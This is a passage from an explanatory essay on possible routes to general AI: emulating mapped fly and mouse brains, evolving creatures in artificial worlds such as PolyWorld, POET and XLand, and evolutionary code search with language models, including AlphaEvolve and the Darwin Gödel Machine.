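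The model is also inactive until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. It has no gap junctions, and it treats dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, say that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their normal resting levels.

In 2025, another team trained an artificial neural network, which did not use the fly's wiring, to make a detailed simulated fly body walk and fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu works, announced that it had connected his brain model to a simulated body. According to DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), every 15 milliseconds the program converts events such as touching food into input for sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads the activity of a few neurons that send commands to the body. Two types of these neurons control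 turning, one controls forward speed, and another extends the mouthparts.

Eon called this the first whole-brain emulation with a body that shows multiple behaviours. But the brain map left out the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs. According to Michael Andregg of Eon, as reported in Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the system therefore connects the brain's signals to movement patterns in the body model. The simulated fly also cannot form long-term memories, because its connections never change. Zanichelli and colleagues would require changing connections, interacting chemical signals and more detailed neurons before calling a model even a minimal emulation. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon had not released the part that connects the brain to the body, so outsiders could not check how much the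 brain contributed.

A newer map of a male fly includes the nerve cord and has about 166,000 neurons in total. Its release led to a series of online demonstrations in which fly brains seemed to play video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available sources did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one rhythm-game demonstration said it was overtrained on a single track and did not work on others.

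### The mouse and the human

| | Worm | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 302 | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Largest detailed map | whole nervous system | whole brain and nerve cord | 0.2% of the brain | 0.00007% of the brain |
| Storage for images of the whole at 10 nm resolution | 4–12 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte (10^18 bytes) | 2–2.8 zettabytes (10^21 bytes each) |

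(The worm's storage is for its whole body.)

The largest mouse map comes from MICrONS, a project that studied a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the same tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, published in 2025, reports more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The dataset is one of the few that combine activity and wiring from the same animal. By January 2025, people had checked the long output fibres, or axons, of only about 1,700 neurons.

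*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a neural network that was trained on recordings of this kind and predicts how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images unlike those in its training data. The network is useful for studying vision, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation because it learned from recorded activity instead of copying the brain's wiring.

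Researchers have also simulated larger pieces of cortex without a map of every connection. A 2024 model from the Blue Brain Project has 4.2 million rat neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A program placed connections where the branches of two neurons came close together, then removed many of them to match measured densities. The result is statistically typical of rat cortex but doesn't reproduce the wiring of any particular rat. The Digital Twin Brain simulation has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues consider simulations of this size mainly tests of whether computers can run them.

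Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder. The state of mapping makes this seem very optimistic. One current project plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain over five years, using two microscopes that each have 91 electron beams. At that rate, imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take about 90 such microscopes, and a human brain about 240,000. (Zanichelli and colleagues give 40 to 50 for the mouse, apparently without counting that the project uses two.)

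### Running a human brain compared with mapping one

Sandberg and Bostrom rank emulations by level of detail, from whole brain regions down to individual molecules. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports their estimates for the three levels that experts at their workshop found most plausible. The table compares these with newer figures. Two rows scale up numbers that Zanichelli and colleagues give for single neurons, and the last column assumes the brain runs at normal speed.

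| Level of detail | FLOP/s for one human brain | FLOP for one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplest spiking neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 | 10^22 to 10^23 |
| Neurons with one to five compartments, Zanichelli and colleagues | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Spiking network, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Electrical detail within neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^22 | 3 × 10^29 |
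| The same with chemical concentrations, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^25 | 3 × 10^32 |

Even a year of simulation at the most detailed of these levels would take less than 2% of the computation for the smaller ape run. The FLOP/s figures probably understate the hardware required, though, because simulated neurons also have to exchange data. A simulation of a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion fairly simple neurons ran 578 times slower than real time on the K computer. By that measure, running it in real time would have required a machine of about 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, at least a thousand times the arithmetic that the simplest neuron model needs.

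Memory is another limit. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron. At the same rate, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (10^15 bytes each), which would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest GPUs they mention. At an assumed price of $5 per GPU-hour, those GPUs would cost $200 million to $400 million a year.

Mapping the brain would cost far more. Recent work on larval zebrafish has cost about $100 per neuron, which would come to $8.6 trillion for a human brain. Checking the local branches of one large neuron in the mouse cortex costs about $400 in labour alone. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum and many are small, so the average might be lower. Checking software is also improving quickly, and one 2025 preprint reported an 84-fold speedup. If that held for a whole human brain, the cost would fall from $400 to about $5 per neuron, or about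 $400 billion in total, which would still pay for running the brain for at least a thousand years.

### Small in bits, but unmeasured

The finished map would be much smaller than the images. The fly's connections fit into about 14 megabytes if each is stored as its two neurons and one byte for its strength. The worm's fit into 25 kilobytes, and adding a hundred two-byte measurements for each of its neurons would keep the total under 100 kilobytes. No one has been able to complete that file, although the worm's wiring has been available for 40 years.

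Unlike the extinct ape, whose genome no longer exists, worms are alive and easy to breed. But researchers have no good way to take all the necessary measurements from one animal. Mapping a worm's wiring kills it, so they have to record its activity first. The worm bends as it moves, which makes its neurons hard to follow. In one of the larger studies, researchers recorded about 150 head neurons for 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two images per second. Electron microscopy then shows the shape of the synapses but little about the molecules in them.

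Larger brains are harder still. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can record individual neurons in a living mouse only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In people, surgeons have used fine probes to record up to about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning how structure determines function in small animals, then using that knowledge to fill in the values for larger brains. A larval zebrafish may be a good test, because one team recorded more than 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons and is now mapping the same fish. But no one knows whether rules learned from a fish would work for a human cortex.

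### Could evolution repair a faulty brain?

If the wiring were right but many other values were wrong, designers could try restarting evolution from the faulty brain. For a worm, this might take little computation. If the strength of each of its 7,600 connections takes one byte to specify, about 61,000 bits are unknown. Choosing the best of 1,000 variants provides at most 10 bits, so finding all the strengths would take at least 6,000 generations, or six million tests.

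The same method looks hopeless for a human brain, because 10^14 synapses would require at least 8 × 10^13 generations. The real number could be smaller, because mixing successful variants speeds up selection and many different settings may work equally well. Gradient descent would also be much faster than random changes, at least for models that allow it. But a badly faulty brain might produce no useful behaviour, and then none of its variants would do better than the others.

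The closest evidence comes from other kinds of optimisation. One team built a model of part of the fly's visual system, with about 45,000 neurons, and trained it to detect motion in videos. They kept the wiring fixed and used training to set the unknown connection strengths and cell properties. The trained model reproduced several known responses of real fly neurons, and it did worse when the researchers altered the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition. So optimisation can recover some missing values when the wiring is right and the task is one the circuit evolved to do.

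Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how the same approach can mislead. They connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. A worm has no legs, so the realistic walking could not have come from an accurate model of the fly's nervous system, and the trained network had instead compensated for the wrong connectome.

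This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to emulate a particular animal, because selection for behaviour could produce the right movements without correcting the brain. It matters less to someone who only wants intelligence and could accept any brain that worked. But they wouldn't know whether the expensive map had helped unless they also ran the same process with scrambled wiring and saw whether it did equally well.

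Harder tests might force more accurate repairs. In another fly study, researchers silenced 23 types of visual neuron, one type at a time, and recorded how males behaved during courtship. They trained a model on the results, switching off the matching part for each silenced type. Although they trained it only on behaviour, its internal activity had a 35% correlation with recordings from real neurons. The model is still far from an accurate copy, and researchers cannot silence neurons in people this way.

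To evolve the brain beyond the original, designers could mutate the strengths of its connections directly. But larger changes, such as adding a brain region, would need rules of development, which a connectome does not contain.

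## Starting from designed animals in artificial worlds

Designers who want brains that can keep evolving could write the rules of development themselves. They would invent an animal simple enough to specify completely, rather than copy a real one, and put it in a world simple enough to compute. This could reduce both the computation required and the complexity of the initial state. Researchers have been building such worlds for more than thirty years, so there are results to examine as well as estimates.

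### PolyWorld

*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes an early world of this kind, which Yaeger built at Apple in the early 1990s. He compared it to Stanley Miller and Harold Urey's attempt to make the molecules of life from simple ingredients, except that his experiment began "at a much higher level of organization". He supplied ready-made genes, nerve cells and an ecology to skip millions of years of evolution.

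PolyWorld is a flat plane where food grows. At every step, the program draws the scene from each creature's point of view and feeds the pixels to that creature's neural network. A few neurons trigger preset actions, such as eating, mating, fighting, turning and moving forward. Every action, including neural activity, uses energy. Dead creatures turn into food, so creatures can live by killing each other. During a creature's life, a fixed rule called Hebbian learning strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together.

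The genome sets statistics for the brain, such as how many groups of neurons there are and how densely each group connects to the others, rather than listing the brain's connections. The program grows a brain from these statistics at birth. This genome is a crude version of the compact, well-organised one that Baum thought evolution needed.

Random creatures often can't sustain a population. Until births keep up with deaths, PolyWorld makes up the shortfall with new random creatures or with offspring of the highest-scoring creatures so far. It scores creatures for eating, mating, moving and living out their full lifespan. Some populations never become self-sustaining. In those that do, PolyWorld stops scoring and selection depends only on survival.

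Several species with different survival strategies evolved, and some reappeared in separate runs. Some emerged with or without certain bugs in the program, so the initial state did not have to be exactly right. The supply of energy mattered more, since life did well in energy-rich worlds and badly in poor ones. But Yaeger placed his creatures at best among the least intelligent living things. He had given them vision, but they could never have evolved a sense of smell without his help.

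He also estimated that scaling up from about 300 creatures, 300 neurons per creature and 1,000 generations to a million of each would take about 10^10 times as much computation. He thought this might be enough to evolve several new species of "computational lab rats" every week. If his workstation managed 10^7 FLOP/s, he would have needed 10^17 FLOP/s, which about a hundred of today's best AI chips can reach in low-precision arithmetic. No one seems to have evolved such species, but the prediction hasn't quite failed, because no one seems to have run PolyWorld at that size either. His factor of 10^10 assumes that computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. If every neuron can connect to every other, the factor is about 4 × 10^13.

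### Evolving bodies and training brains

In a newer approach, evolution finds the body and a learning algorithm trains the brain. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) trained the brain with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that its actions earn a higher numerical reward.

Gupta and colleagues simulated animals with a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, joined by motorised hinges. Mutations could add or remove limbs and change their length, density or joints. The animals lived in three worlds: flat ground, a landscape of random hills, steps and rubble, and a similar landscape where they also had to push a box to a target.

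Each run began with 576 random bodies. Every body got a new neural network, which learned for 5 million rounds of sensing and acting. A body's fitness was its average reward over roughly the last 100,000 rounds. The program then repeatedly picked four bodies at random, made a mutated copy of the fittest, trained the copy from scratch, and removed the oldest body. A run tested about 4,000 bodies over ten generations.

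Within those ten generations, the best bodies came to learn in half the time, although selection never rewarded learning speed. In one lineage, the eighth generation reached the first generation's final score in a fifth of the time. The richer worlds also produced better bodies. When Gupta and colleagues retrained the winners on eight new tasks, those from the box-pushing world outperformed those from flat ground on seven of the tasks.

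But the designers had already done much of the work of finding good bodies. Their rules allow about 10^18 different bodies, so it takes about 60 bits to specify one, compared with about 6 × 10^9 bits for a chimpanzee's genome. Picking the best of four provides at most two bits, so ten generations provide at most about 20. The other 40 bits either did not need to be right or were likely to be right because of the rules. Gupta and colleagues credit their design space for the fairly good performance of the first random bodies. They also made every animal symmetrical, as natural animals have been for about 600 million years. They describe a small-scale version of the trade-off between initial state and computation, in which a designer has to balance the variety of possible bodies against the computation needed to find good ones.

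Evolution also had no influence on how these animals learned. Every child used the same learning algorithm as its parent and started with a random network. A longer run might have produced better walkers but could not have improved the learning algorithm.

*DARLEI* (Nair, Shafiee and Wong, 2023) used the same kind of bodies in a faster simulator, though only on flat ground. In most of the experiments, mutations did more harm than good. Average fitness still appeared to rise with the number of mutations, because fitter ancestors had more descendants and so accumulated more mutations. All the final animals descended from just two of the original ones. Gupta and colleagues had kept more lineages alive, perhaps because their population was larger or because they removed old animals differently.

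### Worlds that generate their own problems

In a fixed world, animals eventually run out of new problems to solve. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried to avoid this by letting the problems evolve too. Their algorithm starts with a two-legged walker on flat, two-dimensional ground. It then adds variations with gaps, stumps and rough patches, and keeps the ones a walker could plausibly master after more training. Each course has its own neural network, which the algorithm improves by testing small random changes and moving towards the ones that work. It also periodically tries each network on the other courses, and replaces a course's network if another does better there.

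These transfers were essential. POET solved courses that networks failed to solve when trained on them directly or on a series of gradually harder versions of the same course. Sometimes the missing skill came from a different kind of course. Something similar happened in the soup of programs that learned polynomials. These results suggest that a neat sequence of tests may fail to raise intelligence.

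Wang and colleagues expect POET to keep producing new problems for as long as its computation and its space of possible environments allow. Here that space contained only obstacles, so POET could produce excellent walking at best. They also argued that competition at a fixed task, such as Go, would never produce an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics, and that the environment, and eventually the rewards, must change. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledged that the original algorithm still had difficulty balancing creativity and optimisation.

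DeepMind tried a much larger space of problems. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a three-dimensional environment in which a program generates both the landscapes and the multiplayer games. DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train successive generations of agents, each of which learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. This is a working example of copying a parent's memories into its offspring, a shortcut suggested in the essay on simulating human evolution.

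The XLand agents learned without human demonstrations and handled a wide range of tasks they had not seen in training. They failed completely on only a small percentage of these tasks, and people could not do those either. The agents are the clearest case of general ability among the systems here, but their ability extended only to games made from the objects and rules DeepMind supplied.

### Sixty thousand animals without a goal

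*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) reports what is probably the strongest recent result in the tradition of PolyWorld. The paper describes a simulation of more than 60,000 animals at once on a grid of about a million squares, with no reward and no learning during life. An animal reproduces by collecting enough material to make a copy of itself, and the program makes small random changes to the numbers in the child's neural network.

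The animals need water, energy and "biomass", the material their bodies are made of. Water flows downhill, and energy grows slowly on biomass that no animal is carrying. An animal that kills another can eat its remains. In some experiments, the animals sense only their own state and the square they are on. In others, they also have a compass or can see a patch of seven by seven squares.

In one experiment, all the initial animals on dry land died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied until food ran short. The population then gradually evolved to survive longer on land. Over generations, animals with a compass came to travel far inland for food and return to the water, and those with vision became better at finding food and attacking. Some of these behaviours appeared only when the world and population were large enough, and larger scale generally made them more stable and consistent.

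This is good evidence that evolution can find useful behaviour without anyone defining what counts as useful. But the designers had made foraging and predation possible. They gave the animals separate actions for attacking, reproducing and eating each resource, but no way to build or say anything. The animals' networks had roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers (parameters) but no memory, so an animal could not remember where it had found water a moment earlier. This rules out most of what people mean by intelligence, however long the simulation runs.

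### The computation behind these results

The table gives a rough upper limit on the arithmetic available to each run, based on assumed speeds of 10^7 FLOP/s for PolyWorld's workstation, 10^10 for each of Gupta's CPUs, 4 × 10^13 for each of Nair's GPUs and 10^15 for Bejjani's.

| Simulation | Number of animals | Hardware and time | Most FLOP available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyWorld | about 300 at once | one workstation, about a week | 6 × 10^12 |
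| Gupta and colleagues | 4,000 in total | 1,152 CPUs, under 16 hours | 7 × 10^17 |
| Nair and colleagues | 600 in total | two GPUs, 3.4 hours | 10^18 |
| Bejjani and colleagues | over 60,000 at once | one GPU, about 10 hours | 4 × 10^19 |

Nair and colleagues reported a 20-fold speed-up over the earlier system, but they compared time per body per worker. Gupta's run used 288 workers and Nair's used ten, so the older system tested more bodies per hour. But each of Nair's bodies trained for six times as long, so both runs simulated about 2 × 10^10 interactions in total and used roughly the same number of FLOP. Running the search on one workstation is useful, but it doesn't increase the savings factor S, which depends on the number of operations.

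The largest run gives some indication of the world's share of the computation. If each parameter takes two operations per step, 60,000 networks of the largest size would need only 6 × 10^15 FLOP for the full 2 million steps, about one part in 6,000 of what the GPU could have done in ten hours. The world didn't necessarily use the rest, because small networks never use a GPU efficiently and moving data takes time. Still, the brains' arithmetic clearly accounted for little of the ten hours. For animals with tiny brains, a designer who counts only the neurons' computation will badly underestimate the total, even if the world is a grid.

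### How much could designers save?

The largest total in the table is about 21 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for all animal brains. On the optimistic view, most of this gap doesn't matter because evolution was wasteful.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that the evolutionary route might need savings of as many as thirty orders of magnitude. They did not offer their "5 or 10 or 25" orders of magnitude as an estimate, but they gave reasons to expect large savings. Natural selection can get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best, whereas an engineer might notice and find a way past it. Engineers could also set intelligence tests that gradually get harder, and they could exploit the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects, which natural selection does not do.

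Optimists roughly estimate that gradient descent could reduce the computation needed by up to ten orders of magnitude, shorter fitness tests by about five, and better-chosen mutations by a few.

The first number comes from comparing two ways to find how each parameter in a network affects the result. With 10^10 parameters, changing them one at a time would take about 10^10 trials. Backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent, finds the effects of all the parameters together, for roughly the computation of three trials. This saving is a large part of why modern AI works, but backpropagation requires a measure of error that the program can trace back through every step of the calculation. An animal's death before it could breed isn't such a measure, at least if the world that killed it contains collisions and predators whose effects the program can't differentiate mathematically.

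Reinforcement learning gets around this by trying actions and seeing what reward follows, but this makes its estimates noisy and removes much of the advantage over evolution. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI found that an evolutionary method could match a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on most of a set of Atari games with only 3 to 10 times as much data. For learning from rewards, the measured reduction in data was therefore at most tenfold, although the networks had far more than ten parameters.

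The figure of five orders of magnitude for shorter tests is also easy to reconstruct. Twenty-five years is about 220,000 hours, so if a well-designed one-hour test measured a person's fitness as well as 25 years of life, it would save a factor of 220,000. But nearly all of Cotra's total comes from worms, and *C. elegans* lives for two or three weeks, so a one-hour test would save less than three orders of magnitude.

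Intelligent animals also have to learn before anyone can test them. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, training took up the first 98% of an animal's life and the test only the last 2%. The designers could not have skipped training altogether, but they found that they could compare bodies with less of it. When they cut training on the new tasks by a factor of five, from 5 million interactions to 1 million, the differences between bodies from simple and complex worlds became clearer. However, such short training may favour quick learners over animals that eventually do better.

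A designer could also simulate fewer animals, fewer generations, or less of each animal's life. A smaller population will usually need more generations to find the same improvements, so the designer has to minimize the product of the three rather than each one separately. The results of Bejjani and colleagues fit this, because some behaviours became less reliable in smaller populations and smaller worlds. A designer who reduced N in their setting would have to accept a larger R in the formula.

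In Cotra's forecasts, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, better algorithms can reduce the computation needed for the evolutionary route by at most five orders of magnitude, to 0.001% of the 2020 requirement. The limit for the route based on a human lifetime is one order of magnitude. If the evolutionary requirement halved every two and a half years, it would reach its limit in about 42 years. The five-order limit is a judgement, and no experiment supports it over four or six.

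### Can the savings be multiplied?

Reductions of ten orders of magnitude from gradient descent, five from shorter tests and three from better mutations would total 18. They would lower Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^23, less than the roughly 10^24 that Google used to train its language model PaLM in 2022. If the factors multiplied, and if any reasonable world would suffice, evolving general intelligence would have been feasible for years. Nobody has done it, but this is only weak evidence against the figure, because nobody seems to have made a serious attempt with that much computation.

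A better reason to doubt the total is that the savings overlap. Gradient descent replaces mutation, so a designer who uses it for the whole search gains nothing from choosing mutations better. Gradient descent also needs the long training that a one-hour test is supposed to avoid. Designers could use gradient descent for learning and evolution for everything else, as Gupta and colleagues did, but each saving then applies to only part of the computation. None of the savings reduces the computation needed to simulate each second of the world.

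The size of the reduction also depends on the starting estimate. Cutting Cotra's total by 25 orders of magnitude would leave 10^16 FLOP, which is hard to believe because Gupta's CPUs could have done that much in about 15 minutes. The same cut to the figure for Shulman and Bostrom's population with the most detailed neuron models leaves about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest AI training runs in recent years. But most of that reduction would come from using simpler neurons, which Cotra's estimate already assumes.

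Researchers have measured much smaller savings outside ordinary gradient-based training. Shorter training saved a factor of five in Gupta's experiment, and choosing better random bytes saved a factor of about 300 in the search for a first self-copying program. Larger savings may well exist, because an evolving population wastes a lot of computation and few people have worked on making a run towards general intelligence efficient. But a saving of 10 or 20 orders of magnitude is a guess about a process that nobody has carried out, so it should carry little weight in a plan.

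### The hard-paths argument

Even a very efficient search will fail if the world doesn't favour general intelligence. The hard-paths hypothesis, as some AI researchers call it, is that few worlds do, and that in most, animals would evolve narrow skills suited to their surroundings and then stop improving in any way that mattered. The easy-paths hypothesis is that many worlds would lead to general intelligence, given enough computation and a capable enough brain.

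General intelligence can evolve in a world only if it is useful there and can be reached by small steps that each help. An animal that understood physics would do very well on Bejjani's grid, at least if it had a memory, but an animal with one per cent of that understanding might do no better than its neighbours.

The history of AI gives some support to the hard-paths view. Researchers once thought that playing chess well would require general intelligence. Then they built programs that played chess better than anyone and could do nothing else, and the same thing happened with Go. A search finds whatever solves the problem it is given, and a narrow solution is usually easier to find than a general one.

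Humans evolved in a world nobody designed, but this tells us little about how common worlds that produce intelligence are, because we were bound to observe at least one success. We can instead look at how many features of our ancestors' lives might have mattered, such as large groups, cooked food, hunting together, choosing mates, long childhoods, teaching, catching cheats, nimble fingers and a flexible voice. A designer has a good chance of including the right features if intelligence needed only one or two of these, but has to know which ones to include if it needed most of them together. Biologists don't know which features were needed.

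Elephants make the worry more concrete. They live long, social lives, have huge brains and can handle objects with their trunks, but they have not developed science. If various species were given as many neurons as humans have, with no extra weight or energy use, and only their brains evolved for another 100 million years, most would probably gain something, because weight and energy use limit their present brains. It's much less clear that many would discover mathematics. Solitary animals would have little use for language, and animals without hands little use for ideas about tools. This is only a thought experiment, and even its most plausible successes are close relatives of ours, so we can't use it to estimate how common good worlds are.

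If the hypothesis is right, these simple worlds don't save the design effort they were supposed to save. The designer doesn't have to reconstruct an ancient forest, but still has to work out which of its features mattered and build a world that has them. Flexible use of objects would be one of the harder features to build. Video games, for instance, rarely let a player break an arbitrary object, sharpen a piece of it and tie it to something else. The effect on R is also worse than that of ordinary bad luck. A designer can keep repeating the same run if each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success. But if only one world in a thousand is suitable, repeating a run in an unsuitable world is useless, so the designer needs a thousand different worlds or an early sign of which ones are promising.

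### Can designers find an easy path?

One reply is that designers can remove obstacles that nature had to overcome. For example, the ability to express complicated ideas in language is of little use unless others can understand them, and vice versa, which may be part of why human intelligence took so long to evolve. A designer can put human language into the world from the beginning. Some people who took the hard-paths hypothesis seriously became less worried about it when GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned a wide range of human concepts by predicting text.

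Others thought that text prediction might turn out like chess, which programs learned to play impressively without any real reasoning. The dispute was partly about whether a model that couldn't reason had the wrong kind of network or whether predicting text just didn't require reasoning. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, which favours the optimists. But developers also trained the later models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and choosing those problems is a way of designing the model's environment.

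Another reply is that a lack of suitable worlds didn't hold AI back. Programs didn't play Go badly because researchers lacked a Go simulator, and in 2020 there were still many games that no program could play well. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether different worlds would have led to general intelligence sooner. A fairer test is to imagine giving researchers algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computation. If they wouldn't know what to train their animals on, the lack of suitable worlds is the bottleneck.

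Designers could perhaps leave the search for good worlds to a program, as POET and XLand do. This is the most promising reply for anyone who wants to evolve intelligence from simple creatures, and the box-pushing experiment suggests that richer worlds do help. But each of these programs searched only a space of worlds that someone had designed. POET could generate a wider gap, for example, but not a river or a way to trade. Enlarging the space makes it more likely to contain a suitable world, but also adds unsuitable ones to search through. Competition between animals can create new problems without a designer, as it did in PolyWorld, but so far those problems have been about food and fighting.

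The designer would also need to recognise progress. Shulman and Bostrom's sequence of intelligence tests would help, since the scores would show how far the animals had come, but evolution might produce animals that were good only at the tests. Without tests, the designer has to look for growing complexity of any kind, and researchers do not agree on how to measure it. *TerraLingua* (2026) attributes the disagreement to definitions that make researchers choose in advance what to measure, although a system that keeps inventing may do so in ways nobody expected. The paper's own artificial world is inhabited by language models, which already contain much of human culture.

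## Starting from a trained language model

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict text. In the process, it learns programming, mathematics and general knowledge. Since 2022, researchers have used such models to supply the mutations in an evolutionary search, where computer programs evolve instead of creatures. The language model proposes a change to a program, and a test determines whether the changed version is used to produce further versions.

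A trained language model is the latest starting point anyone has tried. The initial state includes all the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions, but training set these automatically, so nobody had to specify them by hand. This seems to be an exception to the pattern seen with the ape and the mapped brain, where starting later meant the designers had far more to get right.

### Replacing random mutations

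Random mutation works badly on ordinary programs because changing one character of a Python program often stops it from running. To address this, Joel Lehman and colleagues trained a model on edits that human programmers had made to their own code, and used it to mutate programs (*Evolution through Large Models*, 2022).

They also compared the model with random mutation by putting bugs into a short working program and counting how often a single mutation repaired it. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it never succeeded. The model still sometimes fixed all five in one change. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two, but it probably overstates the model's advantage, because the training data must have included many similar programs.

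FunSearch followed in 2023. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as the first demonstration that language models can write code that helps discover something new and provably correct about an open scientific problem. One of its problems was to find how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each dimension without any three lying in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch raised the best known answer from 496 points to 512. It evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, which took millions of proposals from a fairly small model.

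### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended this method to whole files of code. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It writes a prompt, the text that the language model will respond to. The prompt contains these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided.
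3. A language model replies with pieces of the parent's code and what should replace them. A fast model makes many of these proposals, and a slower, more capable one makes occasional better ones.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores it, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
5. It adds promising programs and their scores to the database, which keeps several populations and several kinds of program so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too soon.

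AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. For matrices with N rows, the number of operations grows roughly as N^2.792 with the new method, compared with N^2.807 with Strassen's. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and improved on it for 14.

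It found these multiplication methods by evolving programs that search for them, starting from a standard program based on gradient descent. One successful line of changes took 15 mutations.

Novikov and colleagues also tried more than 50 open mathematical problems, this time starting from simple or random constructions. The search rediscovered the best known answer for about 75% of them and found a better one for about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record. The method also produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and faster code that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

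AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals, compared with millions for FunSearch. It can spend about 100 hours of computing on testing each one, although many tests take much less. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each evolved program ran for about five hours on one GPU. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, so the method doesn't depend on Google's own software.

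### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that a user cares about. Another line of research applies the same idea to the program doing the improving. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the theoretical version, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

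What evolves is a coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model read, run and edit code. The model itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, never changes. The search starts with one agent and picks parents at random, with a probability proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the fraction of test tasks the agent solved, and n is how many of its children still work. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. A childless agent that solves a fifth gets about 0.047, so the search is about a tenth as likely to pick it. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be picked.

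A second model then reads a record of the parent failing at a task and suggests one general improvement. The parent makes this change to a copy of its code. The new agent attempts ten tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, even those that score below their parents. This mattered because two ancestors of the best final agent had scored below theirs.

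Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
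| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full SWE-bench run produced 80 new agents, about half of which could still edit code. That implies roughly 3,000 attempts at tasks, plus extra attempts for the strongest agents. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per agent. The versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each, so the table compares runs with different budgets. The Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks, so the gap between 38% and 28% is five tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks, against 14.2% for the starting agent.

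Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the starting agent simple, so the rise from 20% to 50% is weaker evidence of rapid self-improvement than it may seem. The starting agent could only view or overwrite whole files. Its descendants learned to replace particular lines, make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. The resulting agent was about as good as the best human-built open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked, and worse than the best closed ones. Human programmers had already worked out many of these tricks, and the language model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

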